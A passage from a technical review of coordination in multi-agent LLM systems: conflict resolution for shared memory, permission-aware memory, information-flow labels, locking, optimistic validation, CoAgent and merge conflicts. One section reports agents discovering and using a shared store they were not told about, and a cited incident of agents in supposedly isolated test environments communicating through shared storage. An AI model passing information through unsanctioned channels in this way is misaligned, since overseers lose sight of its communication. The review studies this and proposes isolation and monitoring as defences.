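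Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a fixed rule instead. Their Conflict Resolution Tracer is ordinary software that sits between the agents and the store. It validates the source of each write, blocks values that keep switching back and forth, compares contradictory claims, and saves the outcome with its history. To compare two claims, it gives each a score

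Ψ = (R + C + T) / 3.

R is recency, which starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. C is the strength of the evidence multiplied by its relevance. A database record has a strength of 0.90, a document 0.75, and an agent's bare assertion 0.30. T is the agent's record of being right on that subject, starting at a neutral 0.5. The agent's stated confidence does not count. If the scores differ by at least 0.05, the software keeps the one with the higher score and archives the other. Otherwise it keeps both.

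Suppose an agent with neutral trust contradicts a database record without offering evidence. Its new claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. If the record also has neutral trust and full relevance, the outcome depends on the record's age.

| Age of the database record | Score of the record | Score of the new claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.70 | 0.60 | The record stays |
| 24 hours | 0.63 | 0.60 | The software keeps both |
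| 3 days | 0.51 | 0.60 | The new claim replaces the record |

With the default settings, an unsupported assertion can replace a database record that is only three days old. A rule that anyone can replay may still be wrong for a particular store. Facts that rarely change, for example, would need a much longer half-life. Keeping both claims also favours the older one, which stays active while the newer one is stored as a pending alternative.

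Jlassi and colleagues compared the tracer with the latest-write rule on Twitter rumours, on answers drawn from conflicting web sources, and on an artificial set of agent memories. The last column gives the share of decisions in which the method picked a wrong value although the right one was available.

| Test set | Rule | Conflicts decided | Right when decided | Right value passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
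| Rumours | Tracer | 73.7% | 17.7% | Not measurable |
| Rumours | Latest write | 100% | 16.0% | Not measurable |
| Web answers | Tracer | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| Web answers | Latest write | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| Artificial memories | Tracer | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |
| Artificial memories | Latest write | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |

The tracer passed over the right value less often in both sets where this could be measured. Its gain in accuracy was statistically clear only on the artificial memories. It also left many conflicts open, and if each open conflict counts as an error, the latest-write rule did better on all three sets. The tracer therefore suits a store where a wrong entry does more harm than a delay, as long as someone eventually settles the open conflicts.

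Replaying the same writes one at a time always produced the same final state. When agents submitted them simultaneously, the state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. The software lost no claims, but which claim was active and which was pending varied from run to run. Fixed rules alone don't make a result repeatable if the order of the writes can change, so the software also needs to control simultaneous changes.

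### Rights that change, and labels that follow information

Permissions also change after an agent has written a memory, as people change jobs and projects end. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, handle this by checking a memory's provenance against the permissions in force at the time of each read. They keep one list of which users may use which agents, and another of which agents may use which resources, such as databases. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may draw on the memories

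M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}.

A(m) and R(m) are the sets of agents and resources that contributed to memory m. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at time t.

Suppose a finance agent wrote a memory using the payroll database. A reporting agent can pass it to another user only if that user may use the finance agent and the reporting agent may use the payroll database. If an administrator withdraws either right, the next read omits the memory without anyone having to edit it. The method fails if the provenance is incomplete, since a memory that doesn't list the payroll database would pass the check.

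In a test with five users and five agents, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted permissions in stages and then withdrew them, asking the same 100 questions each time. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources they had rights to at the time. In another test, where half of the users' questions overlapped, sharing memory cut the use of outside resources by up to 61%. Both tests used simulated users. Withdrawing a right also cannot remove text that an agent has already read into its context.

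That text can also reach other readers if the agent puts it in a summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that gives a yes or no answer, whereas *information-flow control* attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data moves. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply such labels to agents that run commands on a computer. If users A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read anything made from both:

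{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The software stores the label with each new file, so the restriction still holds when a different agent opens the file in a later session. Labels can also mark information as trusted or untrusted. *SPA* (2026) gives the rule that untrusted information should not influence an action that requires trusted inputs.

Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a given sentence, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Once an agent has read a single highly restricted document, the same restriction therefore applies to everything it writes, including unrelated text. A team can limit this by giving the document to a separate agent.

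Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required a person to approve every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But agents' completion rates were lower with Flowsh, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

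### Agents that did not know they were sharing

All these methods depend on the builder knowing which stores the agents share. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agents don't know that they share a store. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. The instructions described the store as attached to the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

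Two of the four agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and the second had to do the same with 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had tasks they could finish alone. At each step, an agent could list the names of stored entries, read an entry, write one or submit an answer. The table shows what the two agents with the joint problem did, both running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

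| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the store and finds it empty | Lists the store and finds it empty |
| 2 | Saves C_B = 34 | Saves C_A = 39 |
| 3 | Lists the store and sees C_A | Lists the store and sees C_B |
| 4 | Reads C_A = 39 | Reads C_B = 34 |
| 5 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 6 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The other two agents in this run both saved a result under the name `eighth_term`, and the second write replaced the first. The agent that lost its entry noticed that the stored value was wrong and still submitted the right answer.

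A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. Both versions then ran three conditions with GPT-6 Astra, using 50 groups of four agents in each. The instructions normally included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", and one condition left them out. In each cell, the first number comes from the original version and the second from the rebuilt one.

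| Store | Told to check again | Groups where an agent read another's entry | Groups where both partners got the joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The private store looked exactly the same to the agents, but no group achieved a joint success with it, so the answers depended on sharing. The instruction to check again mattered because every agent with half of the problem listed the store at the start, when it was still empty. With the instruction, 99 and 97 of the 100 such agents listed it again after their partner had written, and all of those read the partner's value. Without it, none did. Agents without the instruction also saved their own results less often, in 28 and 23 of the 50 groups instead of all 50.

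Models differed greatly in whether they left anything for a partner to find. In the original version of the main experiment, which covered nine models, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents given half of a problem saved no results in 100 groups. But when the researchers placed the partner's value in the store beforehand, both agents submitted the right answer in all 50 groups. Across both versions of the main experiment, an agent saw someone else's entry in a listing in 501 groups, and in 493 of those groups an agent then read one.

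These results don't show that the agents intended to cooperate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results just as often in a private store, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. The tasks also made discovery easy, because both partners' instructions used the names C_A and C_B. With the second researcher's own wording, GPT-6 Astra solved the joint problem in only 13 of 50 groups, though that run also used a different setting for how much the model reasons. The rebuilt version could not confirm the result for GPT-5.4, because badly formatted replies ruined 49 of its 50 groups.

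Abrahamsson and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments communicated through storage they happened to share. They recommend giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended, and separating entries by name where it is. The store should also log who wrote each entry. A monitor can then flag any agent that reads another's work, but it should ignore an agent that returns to its own entry after another agent has overwritten it.

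## How simultaneous changes corrupt shared state, and how to control them

Access rules determine who may write to a shared store, but two agents with permission can still spoil each other's work if they use the store at the same time. Database engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as *concurrency control*. Their methods also work for agents, but with more overhead, because agents are slow and read a lot.

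### Stale reads, lost updates and stale corrections

The renamed function in `utils.py` caused a stale read. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives an exact condition for this error. Suppose agent i reads an item at time r and writes its own result at time w, while agent j writes a new value to that item at time t. Agent i has acted on a stale value if

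r < t < w

and the value j wrote differs from the one i read. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the flight for 14 June.

A *lost update* happens when two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts of it, and each save the whole file. The later save restores the old text of the part the other agent changed, erasing that agent's work. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, by running the project's own test. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) also had four agents write to one shared item with no protection, and they silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

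Yang and colleagues describe a similar error in messages, the *stale correction*. Agent A sends the team a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts carrying out the original plan before it receives the correction.

Uncoordinated writes are common in current coding products. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could create helper agents. It found 804 coordination problems, 26.5% of which were uncoordinated writes. Agents also interfered with each other outside the project's files. In one run, two helpers each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their own test files, so one of them unknowingly continued with the other's files. In another, a helper replaced the machine's copy of Git, and later commands used the altered program.

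### Why agents are more exposed than databases

Agents take a long time between reading a file and writing to it, which greatly raises the risk of a stale read. Suppose other agents change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average. A program that reads the file and writes its result 5 milliseconds later has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of acting on an outdated version. An agent that thinks for two minutes between reading and writing has an 18% chance.

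Lyu and colleagues note that agents also read widely before they start work, searching whole code repositories and listing everything in a cluster. If the agent in the example has read 20 such files, there is a 98% chance that at least one has changed. Most of those changes won't affect its plan, but ordinary software cannot easily tell which ones will.

It is also hard to know what an agent is relying on. In the *S-Bus* tests, agents fetched only 26% of the shared items they referred to in the same step that they used them. For the rest, they relied on text already in their contexts. Software that checks for outdated reads must therefore record what each agent fetched earlier in the session. Keeping this record raised coverage to 99.8% of the items agents reported using, although they often reported items they had not really used.

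### Dependencies and cycles

Software can check whether simultaneous work was serialisable by looking at *dependencies*, which show which agent must come first in any equivalent order of turns. Comparing the result with every possible order would be impractical, because ten agents can take turns in more than 3.6 million different orders.

| Dependency | What happens | Who must come first |
|---|---|---|
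| Read-from | A writes a value and B reads it | A |
| Write order | A writes an item and B then writes it too | A |
| Antidependency | A reads an item and B then changes it | A |

An arrow from one agent to another can show that the first must come before the second. If the arrows never form a cycle, the work is serialisable, and any order that follows the arrows gives the same result. In a cycle, A must come before B and B must come before A, so no order satisfies every arrow. A cycle is a sign of a possible error, but the result can still be correct by luck, for example if the changes the agents missed left the values as they were.

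A stale read on its own produces only one arrow. In the travel example, the flight agent read the date before the other agent changed it, so the flight agent must come first. If the other agent never looked at the bookings, no arrow points back. The work is then serialisable, because booking the flight and then changing the date would also have left a ticket for 14 June. To prevent this error, the team needs a rule that whoever changes the date must check the bookings, and it would need that rule even if its agents worked one at a time.

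If B searched the project for uses of the old name before renaming the function, neither order of the two agents' work is consistent with what they both read. A read `utils.py` before B changed it, so A must come first, but B searched `main.py` before A added the call, so B must also come first.

### Two successful agents and a bad canary

Lyu and colleagues measured a cycle like this on a live Kubernetes cluster. Each service has a *deployment*, which specifies the packaged program to run, called an *image*, and the number of copies. A faulty update had left three deployments, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`, with the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a *canary release* of `geo`, a separate deployment that would use the same image and later receive a small share of live traffic.

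| Time | Action | Image of `geo` | Image of the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | Bad | No canary yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo` | Bad | No canary yet |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the image it read | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments it found | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success. If A had worked first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had worked first, A would have found the canary and repaired it as a fourth deployment. Either order would have produced a good canary, so the actual result matches neither. The dependencies conflict, because A listed the deployments before B added the canary, so A must come first, but B read the image of `geo` before A repaired it, so B must come first.

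The canary had no copies running yet, so it raised no alarm. The fault would have appeared only when the release sent the canary live traffic. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is less certain for A's final check, which listed the canary. A decided that the canary lay outside the incident, but a more suspicious agent might have looked at its image.

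A common precaution is to have agents write to separate places. In Claude Code's team feature, for example, teammates work on different sets of files. The canary agents already followed this rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The error came from what they read, which the team couldn't separate because B's task was to copy something that A was repairing. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* notes the same limit in coding, where agents that write to separate files still read shared ones.

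### Two-phase locking

*Two-phase locking* stops other agents from changing anything an agent has read. An agent takes a *shared lock* on an item before reading it and an *exclusive lock* before writing it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can lock that item. Each agent holds its locks until it finishes its whole task.

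On the canary task, locking worked as follows:

1. Both agents surveyed the cluster and took shared locks on what they read.
2. B asked to create the canary, but this would have changed the list of deployments that A had locked, so B had to wait for A.
3. A asked to change `geo`, which B had locked, so A had to wait for B.
4. After about 16 seconds, both agents were stuck in a *deadlock*. The software cancelled B's work and released its locks.
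5. A finished its repairs. B started again, waited for A's remaining locks, and then built the canary with the good image.

The result was correct, but it took 53.1 seconds. Running the two agents one after the other took 50.2.

### Optimistic validation

With *optimistic validation*, agents work without locks, and the software keeps each agent's writes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the software applies the version check from the `utils.py` example once, to everything the agent read. If all of it is still current, the software publishes the writes. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts again.

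This also produced a good canary, but it took 63.7 seconds. B had started by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs conflicted with something B had read. B lost about 32 seconds of work, even though only the canary's image was wrong. Another problem on a live cluster is that the software can't buffer a change if the agent must see its effect before continuing.

An agent may need many attempts to write to a busy item. If the software rejects a share c of all attempts, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − cᴷ. With 16 agents writing to one item in the *S-Bus* tests, c was 0.856. At that rate, five attempts would give a 54% chance of success, and it would take 20 to reach 95%. Conflicts that come in bursts would require more attempts.

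In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks block a write because of a harmless change. In their example, an agent tries to release a data snapshot. An audit entry and a failed quality test both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed test makes the release unsafe. They tested 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database and timed another program's change to occur just before the agent's write.

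| What the software checks | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Attempts that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the item's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the action's safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write in these tests, whereas 45.5% of attempts to write without a check were unsafe. But somebody has to list the safety conditions in advance. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list did not cover, the condition check missed all five.

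The software should also keep its own record of the version an agent read. Some models miscopied the version number when they proposed a write, and Phi-4-mini did so in 43.7% of its proposals. If the wrong number happened to match the new version, the write passed the check. Across three small models, relying on the model's number led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while using the software's record led to none.

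### CoAgent's notifications and repairs

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, notifies agents of changes so that each can repair only the affected part of its work. The protocol has six rules:

1. The software gives every agent a place in a fixed order at launch. The final result should match the agents working one after another in that order.
2. Every tool declares which items it reads and writes. Where possible, it also comes with a way to undo its writes.
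3. When an agent reads an item, it sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent writes after a later one has already changed the same item, the software undoes and reapplies writes as needed to restore the order.
5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software notifies the later agent before its next step. The agent decides whether its plan depends on the change and repairs its work if so.
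6. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email, must wait until all earlier agents have finished.

The fixed order prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent A must set x to half of y, and agent B must set y to half of x. They work at the same time, so each reads 8 and writes 4. If the software notified both of them, each would see that the other's number had changed and write 2, then 1, and so on without end. If A comes first in the order, the software notifies only B. A leaves x at 4 and B changes y to 2, the same result as if A had finished before B started.

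In the canary test, A came before B. A's repair of `geo` took effect 15.7 seconds into the run, and the software notified B. B read the image again, saw that only the canary's image depended on it, and corrected the canary with one command. B finished this correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds.

The software prepares each undo before the write happens. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. Undoing a write can also invalidate the work of any agent that relied on it. Khan tested this separate problem with supervisor agents that sometimes withdrew their plans. In all 120 such sessions, software that recorded which agents had used each plan prevented them from keeping work that depended on a withdrawn plan.

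CoAgent's guarantee applies only when each agent can do its own task correctly alone, uses only tools that declare what they read and write, and judges notifications correctly. If B had decided that the new image was irrelevant, for example, the canary would have stayed bad.

Ordinary command lines don't specify which items a command will change, so CoAgent includes an agent that builds tools that do, on request. This agent built 25 tools over a series of 71 cluster maintenance tasks. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools acting as a checklist of likely faults, so the gain isn't evidence that CoAgent handles conflicts well.

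### Results on ten conflicting workloads

To compare the methods, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster maintenance tasks and added a second agent to each, whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran every method ten times on each pair with the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run passed if its result matched what the two agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

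| Method | Speed compared with one at a time | Tokens compared with one at a time | Conflicts per run | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | The reference for correctness |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | Not tracked | 13% |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks | Far more than without coordination |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts | Far more than without coordination |
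| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | No deadlocks or restarts | About 5 percentage points below one at a time |

Locking and validation kept the agents from corrupting each other's work but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that saving. It fell short on correctness because, in five of 100 runs, an agent misjudged how a notification affected its task. Locking doesn't depend on that judgement, so a team might still prefer it where an undetected error would do serious harm.

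The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so the 13% does not estimate how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. Khan found less overhead on other workloads. Locking used at most 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a form of validation added about 8% on one workload and no clear overhead on the others. Much of the difference is probably because a conflict in Khan's tests wasted one round of reading and writing, whereas a restart in the CoAgent tests discarded everything the agent had done.

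Working in parallel doesn't always save time. In the study by Li and colleagues, runs that allowed helper agents took longer on average in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark, although helpers improved test scores for all three products on the benchmark with the largest tasks. When working in parallel saves no time, running a team's agents one after another is the simplest form of concurrency control.

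### Cursor's experience with locks and validation

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin described how Cursor tried these methods on much larger teams. At first, all agents were equals. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. Even when the locks worked properly, twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

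Cursor then switched to optimistic validation, which was simpler and more robust, but the agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

The team therefore separated planning from execution. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, which workers completed without coordinating with each other. A judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then save changes to the same version of a project with few conflicts. Cursor also removed an agent that combined the workers' changes, because it slowed the workers down and they could resolve conflicts themselves. Lin's account has no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new roles.

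### S-Bus and the limits of keeping every write

S-Bus applies optimistic validation to text that agents fetch and save through ordinary web requests. The server logs every item an agent fetches, so the agent doesn't have to declare what it has read.

In one of Khan's examples, two agents read a database design that specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent changes the design to SQLite, and the first two then write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. S-Bus would reject both writes and make the agents read the new design.

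Khan tested this with teams of four agents that planned data systems for eight fields, including healthcare and gaming. Each agent wrote its own part of the plan and read the others' parts. Without validation, 590 of 639 writes came from agents that had read an outdated version of another part. With validation, none of 638 writes did, and every agent eventually saved its work. PostgreSQL and Redis, two standard database systems, prevented stale writes equally well in Khan's other tests, so a team doesn't need S-Bus for this protection.

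Preventing stale writes did not necessarily improve the work. In 600 coding runs where each agent had its own item, a language model judged all the results coherent, with or without validation. In another 180 runs, all four agents wrote to the same item, such as an investment plan. The judge found contradictions in all the results with validation and in 85.6% of those without it. For example, one agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. Validation preserved more of the agents' contributions but didn't make them agree. Khan had not checked these coherence judgements against human ones, and the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

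### What perfect concurrency control would leave unsolved

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Yang and colleagues argue that many coordination failures are really failures of concurrency control. They don't expect better models to solve the problem alone, because conflicts become more likely as teams grow and negotiating over each one uses more tokens. They restrict the claim to teams whose agents share something they can change.

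Perfect concurrency control would make the agents' work serialisable, meaning that every result would match one they could have produced by working one after another. It would not prevent failures that can also happen when agents take turns. Yang and colleagues count premature submission among concurrency failures, citing a benchmark on which it made up 37.2% of failures. But a lead agent that submits before its teammates reply produces the same result as one that finishes before they start, which serialisability allows. The team needs a barrier to make the lead wait for their replies.

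A result can also pass the test when a correction arrives too late. If C carries out the original plan before B's correction arrives, the result can match the one produced by running A, then C, then B. Preventing this requires a rule that B's correction must come before C's work. CoAgent's fixed order could supply such a rule, but only if whoever sets the order knows that B must come before C.

Li and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much would remain. They sorted the 804 problems in their runs into four groups.

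| Kind of problem | Share of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 33.2% | One agent overwrites another's file |
| Managing helpers | 29.0% | Nobody takes over when a helper fails |
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | No agent has the job of writing a necessary part |
| Passing on context | 9.3% | A helper's instructions leave out a requirement |

Perfect concurrency control would mainly address the 33.2%. In one run from another group, Kimi Code gave five helpers different parts of a software package but assigned nobody its core module, and the package passed none of its tests. Making the helpers work in sequence would not have given that module an owner. The mix of problems varied between products. Uncoordinated writes made up 62.9% of the problems in Codex, while 39.8% of those in Claude Code came from an uneven division of work, often with too many helpers.

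These are shares of problems rather than of failed tasks. In one run, a Codex helper overwrote files the main agent had written, but the main agent noticed and repaired the damage, and the program passed its test. The groups also overlap. In another run, one helper wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while a second wrote tests that expected text. Li and colleagues classed this as a problem of passing on context, but if the helpers had worked one after the other, the second could have read the first one's file and matched it.

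Khan argues that existing catalogues of failures, including MAST, contain few concurrency errors because the benchmarks behind them rarely make agents compete for the same data. Concurrency errors could therefore make up a larger share of failures in teams that often change the same items. Even so, Cursor's agents kept avoiding hard tasks after validation had replaced the locks, and the agents in Khan's shared-item tests kept contradicting each other.

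*AgentRoom* (2026) found a similar limit when coding agents worked in a shared space that merged their edits automatically. With merging alone, the agents ended up with identical files but had not agreed on what to build. The improvement came from letting agents claim files, announce their progress and look up what the others were doing. The main tests all used one type of web application, and a language model judged most of the results.

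## Working on separate copies and merging them

A team can give each agent its own copy instead of controlling access to one live copy. Coding teams usually do this with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of a project. Each agent has a *branch*, which is a separate line of versions, and a *worktree*, which is a folder that holds that branch's files. When the agent finishes, it saves its changes as a *commit*, and a *merge* combines them with the main copy.

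Agents working on separate copies can't overwrite each other's files, but conflicts between their changes still appear when the copies are merged. The method also requires state that a team can copy and reconcile later, and Lyu and colleagues point out that a live cluster doesn't meet this requirement.

### How CAID divides and merges the work

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describe a system called CAID, in which a manager agent assigns work to several engineer agents. It works as follows:

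1. The manager explores the project and draws a *dependency graph*. An arrow from unit u to unit v means that v needs u. In a code library, a unit is usually a file, and the manager finds the arrows by reading import statements and tests.
2. The manager makes sure the main copy runs, adding empty placeholders for missing functions where necessary.
3. It assigns units that are ready, along with written instructions that name the files and functions.
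4. Each engineer works in its own worktree, which starts as a copy of the main version.
5. The engineer runs the tests that involve its changed files and fixes any failures before it commits.
6. The manager tries to merge the commit. If there is a conflict, the engineer who submitted the commit pulls the latest main version into its worktree, resolves the conflict and submits again.
7. After a successful merge, the manager updates the graph, and the engineer's worktree is brought level with the main copy before its next unit.

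The rule for step 3 is

Ready(v) ⟺ u ∈ C for every arrow (u, v),

where C is the set of units that engineers have completed and the manager has merged. Suppose `app.py` uses both `parser.py` and `storage.py`, which don't depend on anything. Two engineers can write the parser and the storage code at the same time. `app.py` becomes ready only once both are in the main copy, so its author can read the actual function names instead of guessing them.

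Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents reproduce research papers, and in this comparison a language model graded their code. In Commit0, agents write Python libraries and are scored by the share of tests passed. CAID used two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0. The last two columns give CAID's running time and cost as multiples of the single agent's.

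| Benchmark | Model | One agent | CAID | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Commit0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Commit0 | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Commit0 | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6 | 2.9 |

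CAID scored higher in all six comparisons but was slower in each, even though its engineers worked in parallel. Geng and Neubig attribute the slower speed partly to merging, which happens one commit at a time. The largest gain, with MiniMax on PaperBench, came against a single agent that scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Claude's gain on PaperBench was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.046), and GLM's gain on Commit0 was not significant.

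Some of the gain may also come from the team doing more work. Raising the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 made little difference, and sometimes lowered the score. But with Claude on PaperBench, the single agent stopped after 67 steps on average, well below the lower limit, while the team used 168.

To test whether separate copies helped, Geng and Neubig also ran the Claude team in one shared folder, where the manager told the engineers to work on different files.

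| Benchmark | One agent | Team in a shared folder | Team in separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0 | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, the team did better than a single agent only when it had separate worktrees. With a shared folder, the team scored 1.7 points lower than the single agent, but this difference is too small to show that sharing did harm, and Geng and Neubig report no significance test for it. They suggest that isolation mattered more on PaperBench than on Commit0 because the manager had to invent the file structure, whereas Commit0 supplies one.

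Separate copies don't make up for a bad division of work. On the library simpy, four engineers working on different files passed 92.1% of the tests. Eight engineers passed 44.3% after the manager gave several of them functions in the same file. On another library, minitorch, one CAID run passed 8.7% of the tests and another passed 34.3%. In the worse run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on.

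### What a line-based merge cannot see

Git merges two versions by comparing each with the version they both started from. If only one side changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both sides changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a *textual conflict*, which someone must then resolve.

Textual conflicts are common in agents' work. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges for more than 107,000 changes that coding agents had proposed on GitHub, and 27.67% had textual conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of simultaneous proposals and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

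Neither figure includes *semantic conflicts*, in which the text merges cleanly but the combined program behaves wrongly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example from a shop's price service. Agent A speeds up the service by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of each price the service looks up. A also changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever a price changes. Agent B, working on a separate branch, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

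| Step in the merged program | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up an item | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B's function lowers the price | 80 | 100 | |
| The customer looks it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Agent A's code is correct only if every price update clears the cache, and agent B's function doesn't clear it. Git compares lines of text, and the two agents changed different lines, so it merges their changes without a warning. Each agent's tests would also pass on its own branch.

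To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged version. If Fᵢ is the set of tests that fail with change i alone and F is the set that fail after the merge, the number of failures caused by the combination is

Δ = |F \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|.

The separate changes and the merged version need to be run against the same tests. At first, each change alone was run only against its own task's tests, while the merged version was run against both tasks' tests. As a result, faults already present in one of the changes were attributed to the merge.

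They then built 36 tasks in which one change altered a function in Django, a web framework, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. But when agents worked on 417 pairs of real Django changes that touched a common file, only one of 834 runs had a semantic conflict. People had already reviewed the real changes, which may have removed such conflicts, so the rate for unreviewed parallel work remains unknown. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 89 of the 108 runs on the constructed tasks. But the researchers generated that message from the finished change, and agents working in parallel would rarely have such a complete message.

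### CooperBench and the cost of splitting two features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can avoid both kinds of conflict by talking to each other. They wrote 199 small features, each with its own tests, for 12 open-source libraries, and paired features that can coexist in the same version of a library. They confirmed this by writing joint solutions that passed all the tests. The reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of the 652 pairs.

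Two agents each receive one feature. They can exchange messages but cannot see each other's feature descriptions or files. When both finish, the software merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs both sets of tests. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent receives both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
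|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Overall, two agents solved 46% fewer tasks than one. The single agent had an advantage because it could read both descriptions. The two agents could have made up for this by messaging each other, and some models spent up to a fifth of their actions doing so. But turning messages off changed no model's success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

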